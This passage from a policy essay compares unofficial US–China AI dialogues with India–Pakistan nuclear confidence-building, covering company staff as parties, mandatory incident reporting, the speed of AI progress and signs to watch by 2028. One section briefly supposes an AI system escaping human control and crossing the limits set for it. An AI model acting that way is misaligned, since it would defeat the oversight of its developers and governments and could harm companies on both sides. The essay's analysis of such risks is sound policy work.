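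Company staff also attract suspicion because of their position. Gong argued in Hong Kong that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He was responding to Altman and Amodei, whose companies might benefit if slower development made it harder for rivals to catch up. Critics of the Neemrana dialogue were suspicious of retired officials who had come to support peace so late, but few of those officials had a financial stake in the outcome. A dialogue with company staff should therefore also include people from outside the companies, even if they know less about the latest models.

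#### Companies as parties

Pakistan's army and India's government control their countries' nuclear weapons. Private firms build the leading AI systems, and in the United States they learn of an accident before the government does. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said such companies could slow down whenever they liked. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be of little use unless firms had to report incidents to their own governments first. Gong wants reporting to be mandatory, as it is in civil aviation. India and Pakistan never faced this problem, because nobody could build a Prithvi or a Nasr missile without the state knowing.

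#### A danger to both sides

An AI system that escapes human control could attack companies in both the country that built it and its rival. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion in Hong Kong, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Both governments would want to hear of such an event quickly, so the incident channel is more promising than most India–Pakistan measures.

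India and Pakistan have known since 1998 that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both. That shared danger led them to notify each other of missile tests but not to give up missiles. Common danger is a better reason to expect warnings than limits, because each country may still think that being ahead is the best protection.

#### The pace

India and Pakistan took more than six years to get from the Lahore memorandum to a signed agreement on notifying each other of missile tests, and the missiles changed little in that time. AI changes far faster. One common measure is the length of the tasks that the best models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that this length was doubling every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.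 If that continued for two years, the tasks would become about 52 times as long. The trend may not last, and the best models are starting to become too capable for the tests to measure. But even at half that rate, a dialogue that took as long as India and Pakistan's would be discussing systems that were no longer in use.

AI changes so quickly that a threshold based on a model's size or test score may be out of date before officials read it. A dialogue should instead write definitions based on what happened, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission, because these should last longer. The pace also weakens the argument that unofficial work accumulates slowly and should not be judged too soon. The organisers of South Asia's summer school could hope that their students would reach high office in thirty years, but nobody working on AI can plan on that timescale.

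### Signs to look for by the end of 2028

Two years should be enough to tell whether an unofficial AI dialogue is preparing agreements, standing in for absent official talks, or letting governments appear engaged while they avoid negotiating. This requires someone to look for specific events rather than count meetings.

| Sign | What it would suggest | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An official list of reportable incidents uses wording from an earlier, dated unofficial draft | Preparing | Both texts may copy an older one, for example from aviation |
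| Officials answer a proposal in writing and give reasons, even for rejecting it | Preparing | A polite reply costs little |
| Official sessions stop, but the unofficial group still meets and briefs the people who ran them | Filling a gap | Briefings may be private |
| Officials who are asked about a missed session or an unfinished rule point to the experts' meetings | Cover | The experts may really be close to finishing |

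The next serious AI incident would be an even better test than these. If one government warned the other through the official channel within a day or so, the channel would have done what the India–Pakistan foreign secretaries' hotline failed to do in 2022. If the channel did not work and scientists or company staff passed on the warning instead, the unofficial dialogues would have filled a gap, and both governments would have good reason to repair the channel.

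The first sign in the table depends partly on the organisers, who would have to publish dated proposals, as the Ottawa group did. Participants in an AI dialogue that keeps all its drafts private may speak more frankly, but in 2028 they will struggle to show that any of the official wording came from them.
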